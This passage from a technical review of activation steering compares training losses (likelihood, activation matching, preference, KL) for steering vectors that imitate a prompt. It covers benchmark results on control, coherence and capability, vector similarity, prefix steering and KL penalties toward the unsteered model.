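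When the interventions acted at all layers, they all scored above 95 at coherence 80, so the loss hardly mattered. The differences are larger at the prompted model's coherence, where the interventions can also be compared with the prompt itself. These interventions steer the question tokens as well as the response.

| Trait score at the prompt's coherence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
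|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, likelihood | 85.6 | 85.9 | 73.6 |
| Constant, activation matching | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-dependent, likelihood | 94.4 | 82.3 | 65.7 |
| Token-dependent, activation matching | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Steering prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Activation matching scores higher in five of the six comparisons between losses, mostly by 5 to 18 points. Combined with a token-dependent strength, it also outscores the prompt in all three models, by a point or less in the two Llama models and by 12 points in Qwen.

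### IFEval

The order reverses on format instructions. The scores below are for token-dependent interventions. Each is the percentage of responses that IFEval's script accepts, averaged over instruction types.

| Accuracy (%) | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| One layer, likelihood | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| One layer, activation matching | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
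| All layers, likelihood | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| All layers, activation matching | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
| Steering prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

When the intervention is applied at one layer, training with the likelihood loss gives better results in every model, by 27 points on average. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute the gap to the intervention's single direction, which can't reproduce the prompted activations for some instructions.

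The all-layer results partly support this explanation. An all-layer intervention has dozens of directions, one per layer, and later ones can correct errors left by earlier ones. Intervening at every layer instead of one raised accuracy by 20 to 32 points under activation matching. Under likelihood, it raised accuracy by at most 14 points and slightly lowered it in Mistral. The average gap between the losses shrank to 9 points and almost vanished in Gemma-2-9B. However, an all-layer intervention can also supply what the prompt contributes at later layers, so the results would look similar if single-layer interventions were limited by acting at only one layer rather than by having only one direction.

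The explanation fits the results for constant vectors less well. When applied at all layers, these vectors have as many directions as the token-dependent interventions, yet activation matching scored 18.5 to 48.5 points lower than likelihood. The largest gap was in Phi-3-mini, where activation matching reached 13.4% and likelihood reached 61.9%. The vectors' fixed strength must therefore account for much of the failure.

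Averaging is one possible cause. Suppose a format instruction shifts the activation by 10 at one token in 50 and does nothing elsewhere. The constant vector with the lowest squared error at that layer has a length of 0.2, which is probably too short to change any output. Training with the likelihood loss can produce a longer vector if adding it at the other tokens does little harm to the predictions. Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the strength at 1 on IFEval for a fair comparison with the method of Stolfo and colleagues, so they could not lengthen the vector after training. They did search over strengths for persona traits, which may be why constant vectors trained to match activations did so well there.

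Constant vectors applied at one layer mostly failed with either loss. With the vector trained on the likelihood loss, Phi-3-mini's accuracy was 11.6%, no better than without steering. Replacing that vector with a token-dependent intervention raised accuracy to 62.8%, a 51-point improvement that is larger than any difference between the losses on this benchmark.

When Heyman and Vandeputte kept the instruction in the prompt, adding the one-layer constant vector trained on likelihood, which had failed without the prompt, raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points over the prompt alone. Token-dependent interventions at one layer raised it further, and training on likelihood again gave higher accuracy than activation matching in all four models. With the prompt present and steering at all layers, each loss gave higher accuracy in two models.

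The token-dependent intervention applied at all layers and trained on likelihood beat the prompt in three of the four models when the five instruction types that need an argument were excluded. It still fell 7 points short of the prompt in Gemma-2-9B.

### AxBench

On AxBench, which is scored from 0 to 2, the better loss depends on the model.

| Intervention | 2B, likelihood | 2B, activation matching | 9B, likelihood | 9B, activation matching |
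|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant | 0.504 | 0.311 | 0.633 | 0.903 |
| One layer, token-dependent | 0.618 | 0.367 | 0.667 | 0.90 |
| All layers, constant | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.757 | 1.053 |
| All layers, token-dependent | 0.690 | 0.871 | 0.827 | 1.120 |

Prompting scores 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.075 on the 9B model. Activation matching with the all-layer token-dependent intervention scores higher than prompting on both models. The published difference-of-means scores are 0.178 and 0.322, lower than those of any trained intervention.

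The reversal at one layer comes mainly from whether the concept appears at all. On the 2B model, the judge's mark for the concept averages 0.588 with the likelihood vector and 0.350 with the activation-matching vector. On the 9B model, the averages are 0.821 and 1.043, respectively.

The strength of the teacher may explain part of this. Activation matching copies the prompt's effect on the model, which is weaker in the 2B model. The likelihood loss uses GPT-4o mini's responses as its target, and these contain the concept whether or not the smaller model would follow the prompt. But a weak teacher can't be the full explanation, since activation matching does clearly better on the 2B model when a token-dependent intervention acts at all layers.

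The responses come from GPT-4o mini rather than the prompted teacher. Activation matching still uses the teacher's activations, but records them while the teacher processes GPT-4o mini's text. These scores therefore measure how well each loss produces a concept, and provide little evidence of which loss copies the prompted teacher more faithfully.

Training details also have a large effect on scores. Heyman and Vandeputte's likelihood vectors score almost the same as ReFT-r1, a closely related method that reached 0.509 and 0.630 in the original AxBench paper. The likelihood vectors that Wu and colleagues trained for comparison with RePS, using randomly sampled strengths, scored higher on the same concepts. On the 9B model, the improvement is 0.155 with the same loss and intervention, which is more than half of the 0.270 by which activation matching beats likelihood in the table.

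### What else differs besides the loss

On persona traits, likelihood training and activation matching use the same filtered responses, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the loss. The difference of means uses different data and a different target.

| On persona traits | Difference of means | Likelihood | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses used | Written under positive and negative prompts | Written under positive prompts | Written under positive prompts |
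| Uses prompted activations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where it compares | One layer | Next-token probabilities | The steered layer and all later ones |

Unlike a difference of means, activation matching depends on how the activations are paired. Its 32-point lead over the difference of means in Llama-3.2-3B could come from this pairing, from leaving out the negative prompts, or from the loss terms for later layers. Comparing it with the average prompt shift on the same positive responses, which is the solution when the loss covers only one layer, would isolate the effect of the later-layer terms, but Heyman and Vandeputte don't make this comparison.

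The later-layer terms also complicate the comparison with likelihood, because activation matching trained on the steered layer alone might have done worse on persona traits or failed even more badly on IFEval.

Filtering out failed responses could also favour likelihood on IFEval, where prompts fail fairly often, because it should affect activation matching, like the KL loss, less than likelihood. If this were the main cause, the gap between the losses should be widest where the prompt is least reliable. At one layer, Mistral has the lowest prompted accuracy and the widest gap, as expected, but Gemma-2-2B has the second-lowest accuracy and the narrowest gap. Filtering is therefore probably not the main cause.

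Heyman and Vandeputte also loosened the filter when fewer than 20 responses for an instruction passed, keeping the 20 most coherent ones that followed the instruction. For the Stolfo method they ran the original code, which doesn't apply this filter, so the difference between that method and theirs is partly a difference in data.

This controlled comparison did not include a KL loss on full distributions or a preference loss. For RePS, a preference loss, Heyman and Vandeputte only quote the published AxBench scores. The RePS vector scores about the same as their activation-matching vector on the 9B model and nearly twice as high on the 2B model. But RePS used its own training settings, which alone can change a score considerably.

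Adding a preference loss would have required a second response to every question, a drawback that Bao and colleagues also point out. A KL loss could use the existing triplets, and it would be especially informative because activation matching and likelihood differ in two ways. Activation matching compares activations and uses the teacher's internal response to the prompt, while likelihood compares outputs and uses only text. A KL loss would keep the teacher but compare outputs.

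### Do different losses find the same vector?

Heyman and Vandeputte compared the sycophancy vectors for Llama-3.2-3B by cosine similarity. Vectors from single-layer training resembled one another more than vectors from all-layer training did. The difference of means was most similar to the vectors from token-dependent interventions trained on activation matching. The least-squares argument roughly predicts this, since both kinds of vector are fitted to activations, although the later-layer terms and the varying strength keep them from being identical.

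*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also found that vectors computed from activations in different ways were similar. It compared the difference between two groups' mean activations with the weights of a logistic regression classifier trained to separate the same groups. The average cosine similarity across layers was between 0.94 and 0.99 for compassion in two models and honesty in Llama, and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen.

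Vectors trained on outputs can be completely different. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor. They wanted vectors that make a model mention the hint in its reasoning. They built two such vectors as differences of means, one from the model's own answers and one from templates, and trained two more with a likelihood loss on suitable completions.

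The two differences of means had a cosine similarity of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B. The likelihood vectors were almost perpendicular to them, with similarities between -0.04 and 0.04. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues scaled all four vectors to the same length and added them at the same layer, each one made this model mention the hint 24 to 28 percentage points more often on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. The evidence that such different vectors can have similar effects comes mainly from this one setting. Steering had little effect in the two smaller models, so the vectors' effects there would be similar regardless of their directions.

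Two vectors with a low cosine similarity may still produce the same behaviour through a component they share. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and share a component of length $s$, and the rest of each is perpendicular to everything in the other. Their cosine similarity is then $s^2$. At a similarity of 0.04, the shared component would be a fifth as long as each vector, but it might cause most of the change in behaviour. The remainder could lie in flat directions, which barely affect the output. The vectors could also reach the same behaviour by different routes, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

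*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compares a difference of means, a likelihood vector and a preference vector for one concept, refusal, at the same layer in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. All three vectors worked about equally well, but their pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. One might expect higher similarities, because some of the text used to train the likelihood and preference vectors came from a model steered with the difference of means.

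Even the likelihood and preference vectors were not very similar, although Wu and colleagues had found high similarities between likelihood and RePS vectors. The weights in the loss may explain this discrepancy. Cheng and colleagues used a one-directional form of RePS and multiplied the log-probability gap in $\beta^+$ by a small constant, 0.02 for the Gemma vector they selected and 0.00001 for the Llama one. A gap of 200 nats then gives a weight of 4 for Gemma and 1 for Llama instead of 200, so the losing response has a real influence and the loss no longer behaves like a likelihood loss. They also selected preference vectors after one or two passes through the data and likelihood vectors after eight or nine, which could have increased the difference.

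To compare how the vectors act, Cheng and colleagues scored every connection between the later parts of the network by how much of the steering effect it carries. They measured this effect by how much steering favours the steered model's next token over the unsteered model's. When they kept about a tenth of the connections active and set the rest to their unsteered values, they reproduced at least 85% of the effect. They call the connections kept active a *circuit*.

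The circuits were much more alike than the vectors. Cheng and colleagues found that a larger circuit for one vector contained about 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for another. The larger circuits covered at most 15% of the network's connections, so chance would give at most 15% overlap. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10%. The vectors' effects still differed somewhat in Gemma's later layers, where the difference of means and the preference vector promoted similar words through some of the same attention heads, but the likelihood vector did not.

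Cheng and colleagues also found that they could set about 85% of a vector's coordinates to zero in Gemma, and 96% in Llama, while keeping most of its effect. The remaining coordinates overlapped between methods more than chance would predict. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods converge on a small shared set of important dimensions. That would fit the idea that the vectors share a component and otherwise differ in ways that don't matter.

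The overlap in coordinates is weaker evidence than the circuit comparison. Cheng and colleagues chose which coordinates to keep by how strongly the output responds to a change in each one, averaged over increasing steering strengths. If the later layers were linear, that response would depend only on the model and the text, so even a random vector would keep the same coordinates on the same text. Some of the overlap may therefore come from using the same model. The circuit scores depend more directly on what each vector changes. However, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that refusal may be a special case and that they tested only one layer per model.

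## What imitation costs in fluency and capability

A steering prompt alone can make a model's answers worse. Heyman and Vandeputte found that putting IFEval's format instructions in the prompt lowered average coherence from 92.4 to 84.6 in Phi-3-mini and from 90.5 to 81.5 in Mistral-7B. The drop was 5.7 points in Gemma-2-2B and 1.8 in Gemma-2-9B. Some of the drop may come from the judge, which could mark an answer down for an unusual format.

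An exact copy of the prompted teacher would lose as much fluency and capability as the teacher does. The damage added by the intervention is therefore the steered model's loss minus the teacher's, which can be negative. In Mistral, the one-layer token-dependent intervention trained on likelihood followed instructions about as often as the prompted model. Its coherence was 87.6, and a likely reason is that incoherent replies were filtered out.

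### Coherence under the two losses

When the token-dependent intervention acts at all layers, activation matching gives more coherent text than the likelihood loss in all four IFEval models. But most of the models also follow fewer instructions with activation matching, and a weaker intervention is less likely to reduce coherence. To account for this, the lower half of the table shows the coherence lost divided by the accuracy gained, both relative to no steering.

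| | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coherence** | | | | |
| No steering | 92.4 | 94.3 | 90.5 | 96.6 |
| Steering prompt | 84.6 | 88.6 | 81.5 | 94.8 |
| Likelihood | 85.4 | 90.6 | 84.1 | 82.3 |
| Activation matching | 87.7 | 91.2 | 85.7 | 95.1 |
| **Coherence lost per 10 points of accuracy** | | | | |
| Steering prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
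| Activation matching | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

In Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B, the two losses degrade the model by about the same amount per instruction followed, so activation matching's lower success rate explains nearly all of its advantage. In Mistral, the lower success rate explains about half of the advantage, which is only 1.6 points.

On Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, the two interventions have almost the same accuracy (71.3% for activation matching and 71.9% for likelihood), but their coherence differs by 12.8 points. Leaving out the instruction types that need an argument barely changes this gap, and the gap remains when the instruction stays in the prompt. Adding the likelihood intervention to the prompted model lowers coherence from 94.8 to 80.0, while adding the activation-matching one lowers it only to 93.5. Since the prompt is present in all three cases, the interventions must cause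 these drops.

The likelihood loss doesn't always do this to Gemma-2-9B. Its coherence was 95.5 with a token-dependent intervention at one layer and 94.4 with constant vectors at every layer. The damage occurred only when the intervention varied in strength and was applied at every layer. A plausible explanation is that the likelihood loss doesn't constrain the intermediate activations, which gives dozens of jointly trained interventions more room to push them into unnatural states. But the same combination did no comparable damage in the other three models, so this isn't a general pattern.

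### Concept, relevance and fluency

AxBench's judge scores concept, relevance and fluency separately, which makes it easier to see where quality drops. These are the average scores for all-layer token-dependent interventions.

| Marks from 0 to 2 | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompt | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 |
| Gemma-2-2B, likelihood | 0.779 | 1.700 | 1.046 |
| Gemma-2-2B, activation matching | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 |
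| Gemma-2-9B, prompt | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 |
| Gemma-2-9B, likelihood | 0.947 | 1.660 | 1.076 |
| Gemma-2-9B, activation matching | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 |

Fluency hardly varies. With activation matching, the 2B model expresses the concept much more often than it does with the prompt, but answers the question less well. An exact copy of the prompt's effect would have matched the prompt's scores on both, so this intervention behaves more like a stronger version of the prompt.

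AxBench's scoring encourages trading relevance for stronger expression of the concept. If a response scores 1 for concept and 2 for relevance, a small gain in the concept score raises the harmonic mean four times as much as an equal gain in relevance. Choosing the steering strength with the best overall score will therefore often reduce relevance.

It's hard to attribute this to the loss. With constant vectors at all layers of the 2B model, both losses reach a concept score of about 1.01, and activation matching has lower relevance (1.281, against 1.435 for likelihood). But on the 9B model, activation matching scores higher than likelihood on concept, relevance and fluency with either kind of all-layer intervention.

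### Knowledge and reasoning

None of these scores measures capability, and the coherence score does not depend on whether an answer is correct. Heyman and Vandeputte report no tests of knowledge or reasoning, so their work does not establish whether activation matching preserves either better than likelihood training does.

Bao and colleagues did run such tests, on vectors trained with a likelihood loss and with a preference loss. The preference loss was the steering half of RePS, without its suppression term. They used tinyMMLU and tinyGSM8K, short versions of the MMLU exam questions and the GSM8K arithmetic word problems. Each figure below is an average over 50 AxBench concepts. "Every token" means the vector acts on the whole prompt and response, and "four tokens" means it acts only on the first two and last two tokens of the prompt.

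| Accuracy (%), tinyMMLU / tinyGSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0 / 79.0 | 74.0 / 93.0 | 74.0 / 97.0 |
| Steering prompt | 53.7 / 61.0 | 62.1 / 88.6 | 63.8 / 93.4 |
| Every token, likelihood | 41.5 / 10.7 | 54.2 / 8.6 | 41.1 / 6.6 |
| Every token, preference | 37.8 / 5.6 | 41.3 / 4.2 | 39.2 / 6.9 |
| Four tokens, likelihood | 52.9 / 50.5 | 55.4 / 68.4 | 58.4 / 78.2 |
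| Four tokens, preference | 51.3 / 50.3 | 56.2 / 66.8 | 59.2 / 79.2 |

Telling Gemma-2-9B to work a concept into its answers lowers its tinyMMLU score by 12 points, and a learned change that copied the prompt's effect perfectly would lower it by the same amount. But vectors that act on every token reduce capability far more, and almost eliminate the model's ability to do arithmetic.

When the vector acts on every token, the preference loss usually reduces fluency and capability more than the likelihood loss does, most clearly on Gemma-2-9B's tinyMMLU score. This is at least partly because it steers more strongly. On that model's tinyGSM8K answers, the judge's average concept score was 1.348 with the preference loss and 0.956 with the likelihood loss. Training also set the steering strength in these experiments, so any overshoot went uncorrected. When the vector acts on four tokens, the choice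 of loss makes no clear difference.

Fluency was also a poor indicator of capability in these results. When the likelihood vector acted on every token in Qwen, the judge gave the model's tinyGSM8K answers an average fluency score of 1.190 out of 2, close to the prompted model's 1.273. Yet the steered model solved only 6.6% of the problems, while the prompted model solved 93.4%. Relevance was a better indicator, averaging 1.185 for the steered model and 1.954 for the prompted model.

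The model may retain some of the arithmetic ability it appears to have lost. Bao and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the right number. Vectors for programming concepts sometimes made the model write Python code that would have computed the number, and they marked this wrong. Damage from vectors applied at every token could also be smaller in an ordinary short conversation. The test prompts include five worked examples and run to about 1,000 tokens, whereas the AxBench instructions average about 20, so these vectors change the activations at far more tokens before the model begins to answer.

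### Adjusting the strength

The simplest remedy is to reduce the vector's strength. Halving the strength of the likelihood vector on every token raised tinyGSM8K accuracy from 8.6% to 75.2% in Gemma-2-9B and from 6.6% to 82.0% in Qwen. These accuracies were higher than those from steering four tokens at full strength. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy reached only 33.6%. The preference vectors recovered less accuracy in all three models. Weaker steering also reduces control, and Bao and colleagues found that reducing the strength did not remove the trade-off.

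Heyman and Vandeputte use binary search to find the intervention strength that gives a chosen coherence on persona traits. They start with a range from 0 to 10 and test the midpoint, then keep the upper half if the text is more coherent than the target or the lower half if it is less. The search ends when the range is less than 0.01 wide or it reaches its step limit. Each step requires a new batch of responses and judge scores. The procedure assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength rises. Some interventions lose both coherence and the trait past a certain strength, and constant vectors at all layers seem more prone to this than token-dependent ones.

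A coherence target makes the steered model match the target rather than the prompted model, which is the teacher. Even if the target is set to the teacher's average coherence, the steered model's trait score can still be far from the teacher's. If training has already fitted the intervention to the teacher's activations, changing its strength to meet the target will generally move the steered model's activations away from the teacher's.

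Learning the strength along with the direction avoids the search. Bao and colleagues start the strength at a multiple of the square root of the model's width and, in most of their best settings, give it a larger learning rate than the direction. Compared with sampling strengths in training and searching for one afterwards, this raised the AxBench score of likelihood vectors from 0.663 to 0.736 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.788 to 0.821 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.798 to 0.919 in Qwen. The preference vectors gained less, and did not improve in Gemma-2-9B. The method needs more tuning in advance, but they estimate that avoiding the search makes up for this after about 55 vectors.

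A vector strength learned from the teacher's own text should also be more faithful to the teacher than one chosen by a judge's score, but learning the strength does not protect other abilities. The vectors that nearly eliminated the model's ability to do arithmetic had learned strengths, and none of their training examples were included to penalise arithmetic errors.

### Steering only a few tokens

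The four-token vectors in the table are *prompt-only steering vectors*. They are applied only to the prompt, and attention carries their effect into the response. If the intervention includes the last prompt token, it also directly affects the first word of the response.

Bao and colleagues compared steering different sets of tokens on ten concepts per model. Steering the whole prompt expressed the concept most strongly but gave poor overall scores, because the answers got worse. Steering only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt gave the best overall score in all three models. In the full AxBench test, with a preference loss, this arrangement scored 0.803 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.905 in Gemma-2-9B and 1.102 in Qwen, compared with 0.769, 0.886 and 0.982 for vectors on every token. It beat prompting in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen. For a 20-token prompt and a 128-token reply, it adds about 1/37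 of the computation that a full-sequence vector adds.

A short intervention can lose its influence over a long context, which complicates the capability results. On tinyGSM8K, likelihood vectors applied to four tokens had concept scores of only 0.330 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.506 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.184 and 0.956 for vectors applied to every token. Part of the accuracy they preserved in those models therefore came from weaker steering. Qwen, the largest model, allows a fairer comparison because its concept scores were almost equal, at 1.016 with four tokens and 1.024 with every token. Its accuracy was 78.2% with four tokens and 6.6% with every token, so steering only the prompt preserved most of the model's arithmetic accuracy without weakening the steering.

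Zhu and Zhu test a related method that needs no new training. *Prefix steering* applies an existing steering direction for a short span, starting at the final prompt token. They tried it in four models on five tasks, either adding a vector to the activation or rotating the activation towards the steering direction while preserving its length. Steering even a single token often kept much of the control that continuous steering gives, with less damage to general abilities. The trade-off between control and general abilities was competitive with prompting and sometimes better. Brief steering could also still control the format of the final answer after a long stretch of reasoning.

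This seems to conflict with Bao and colleagues' warning that vectors made for the full sequence can't simply be applied to a few prompt tokens, because the best directions differ and the strength must be chosen again. Both claims can hold if prefix steering uses the right strength. Zhu and Zhu vary duration and strength together, and their analysis of attention gives conditions under which strong steering at one token approximates weaker steering at several. The tasks also differ, and making a model mention an arbitrary AxBench concept may require a more precise direction than changing the format of an answer.

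Both methods are attractive for faithfulness because they work through attention, as a prompt does, so attention determines how much the change affects each response token. This could reproduce the uneven shift a prompt causes without needing a probe. But the evidence so far is about control and capability, not faithfulness. Bao and colleagues trained on GPT-4o mini's responses without an activation-matching loss, although such a loss could compare response activations while the intervention changed only the prompt.

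All these vectors differ from a steering prompt in one measured respect, which is that they are harder to override. Bao and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini rewrite test questions to tell the steered model to avoid the concept. Preference vectors acting on every token at full strength resisted best, while prompt-only vectors gave a better balance between resistance and benchmark accuracy. Resistance is useful if the steering prompt was meant to enforce a rule, but it is a drawback if users were meant to be able to override the prompt. The test measures robustness and provides little evidence about safety in general, such as whether a steered model still refuses harmful requests.

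### Staying close to the unsteered model

A more direct way to limit damage is to add a penalty for changing the model's output. The usual penalty is the KL divergence from the steered model's distribution $p_S$ to the unsteered model's, $p_0$. It is similar in form to the KL loss towards the prompted teacher, but its target is the unsteered model.

Suppose an objective combines imitation with this penalty, using reverse KL for both:

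$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_0).$$

If the intervention could produce any distribution, the minimum would be

$$p_S(y) \propto p_T(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}\; p_0(y)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}},$$

a compromise between the two models. Take the earlier case in which the plain model flatters 20% of the time and the prompted teacher 80%. With $\lambda = 1$, the best steered model flatters 50% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it does so 76% of the time. On questions where the prompt should act, the penalty simply undoes part of the imitation.

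On a question where the prompt should make no difference, $p_T$ and $p_0$ are ideally the same, so both terms have the same minimum. The penalty then discourages side effects, such as a flattery vector changing the model's answers to arithmetic questions, without making imitation worse. In practice, steering prompts do have side effects, as the benchmark results show. On the questions they affect, the penalty makes the steered model match its teacher less closely, which probably improves the model.

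It therefore makes sense to apply the penalty only to questions unrelated to the prompt's purpose, much as SteerDistill treats corrected turns differently from the rest. Someone must then decide which questions are unrelated, and a constant vector may not be able to meet the objectives for both sets of questions.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, tested such a penalty in MISVO, a method for raising a response's score from a reward model rather than imitating a prompt. For each new question, MISVO learns a separate vector for every position in the response and adds it just before the unembedding matrix. Over 16 or 32 rounds, it samples responses, scores them and adjusts the vectors, then returns the best response found.

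The exact KL for a whole response is awkward to optimise, because estimates of how steering changes the later text are noisy. Entesari and colleagues replace it with

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t u_t^\top \bar F_t\, u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the vector at position $t$ and $\bar F_t$ is the Fisher matrix there, averaged over text from the unsteered model. They estimate the matrices once, from the first round of samples, and prove that for small vectors the gradient agrees with that of the exact KL to first order.

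The comparison of penalties used 100 prompts and a model with 1.2 billion parameters. KL here is the total over a response of up to 512 tokens, measured on text from the unsteered model.

| | Reward | KL from the unsteered model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| MISVO's penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Direct estimate of the KL | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on the vectors' length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
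| Best of 256 unsteered samples | 8.89 | – |

MISVO's penalty reduced the KL by 71% without lowering the reward. The vectors' total length fell by 28%, which alone would have roughly halved the KL, so the penalty must also have moved them towards directions with less effect on the output. The penalty on length nearly stopped the steering. A smaller weight on it might have done better, and Entesari and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish the best trade-off for each penalty.

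Across seven combinations of model and task, MISVO had the highest average reward in six, counting a tie with picking the best of many unsteered samples. This is not evidence that capability was preserved. One task was programming, but the reward was the share of unit tests passed, so training directly targeted the ability being measured. The study measures coherence as the similarity between embeddings of the question and the answer, which shows whether they are on the same subject.

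A penalty weighted by effect on the output can remove much of the disturbance while keeping the intended gain, and this is the result most relevant to copying prompts. The penalty worked because many different responses can earn a high reward, including some that are fairly likely under the unsteered model. Imitation allows less choice of responses. If the prompted teacher is 20 nats away from the unsteered model on some kind of question, a steered model that stays within 5 nats of the unsteered model can't copy the teacher exactly.
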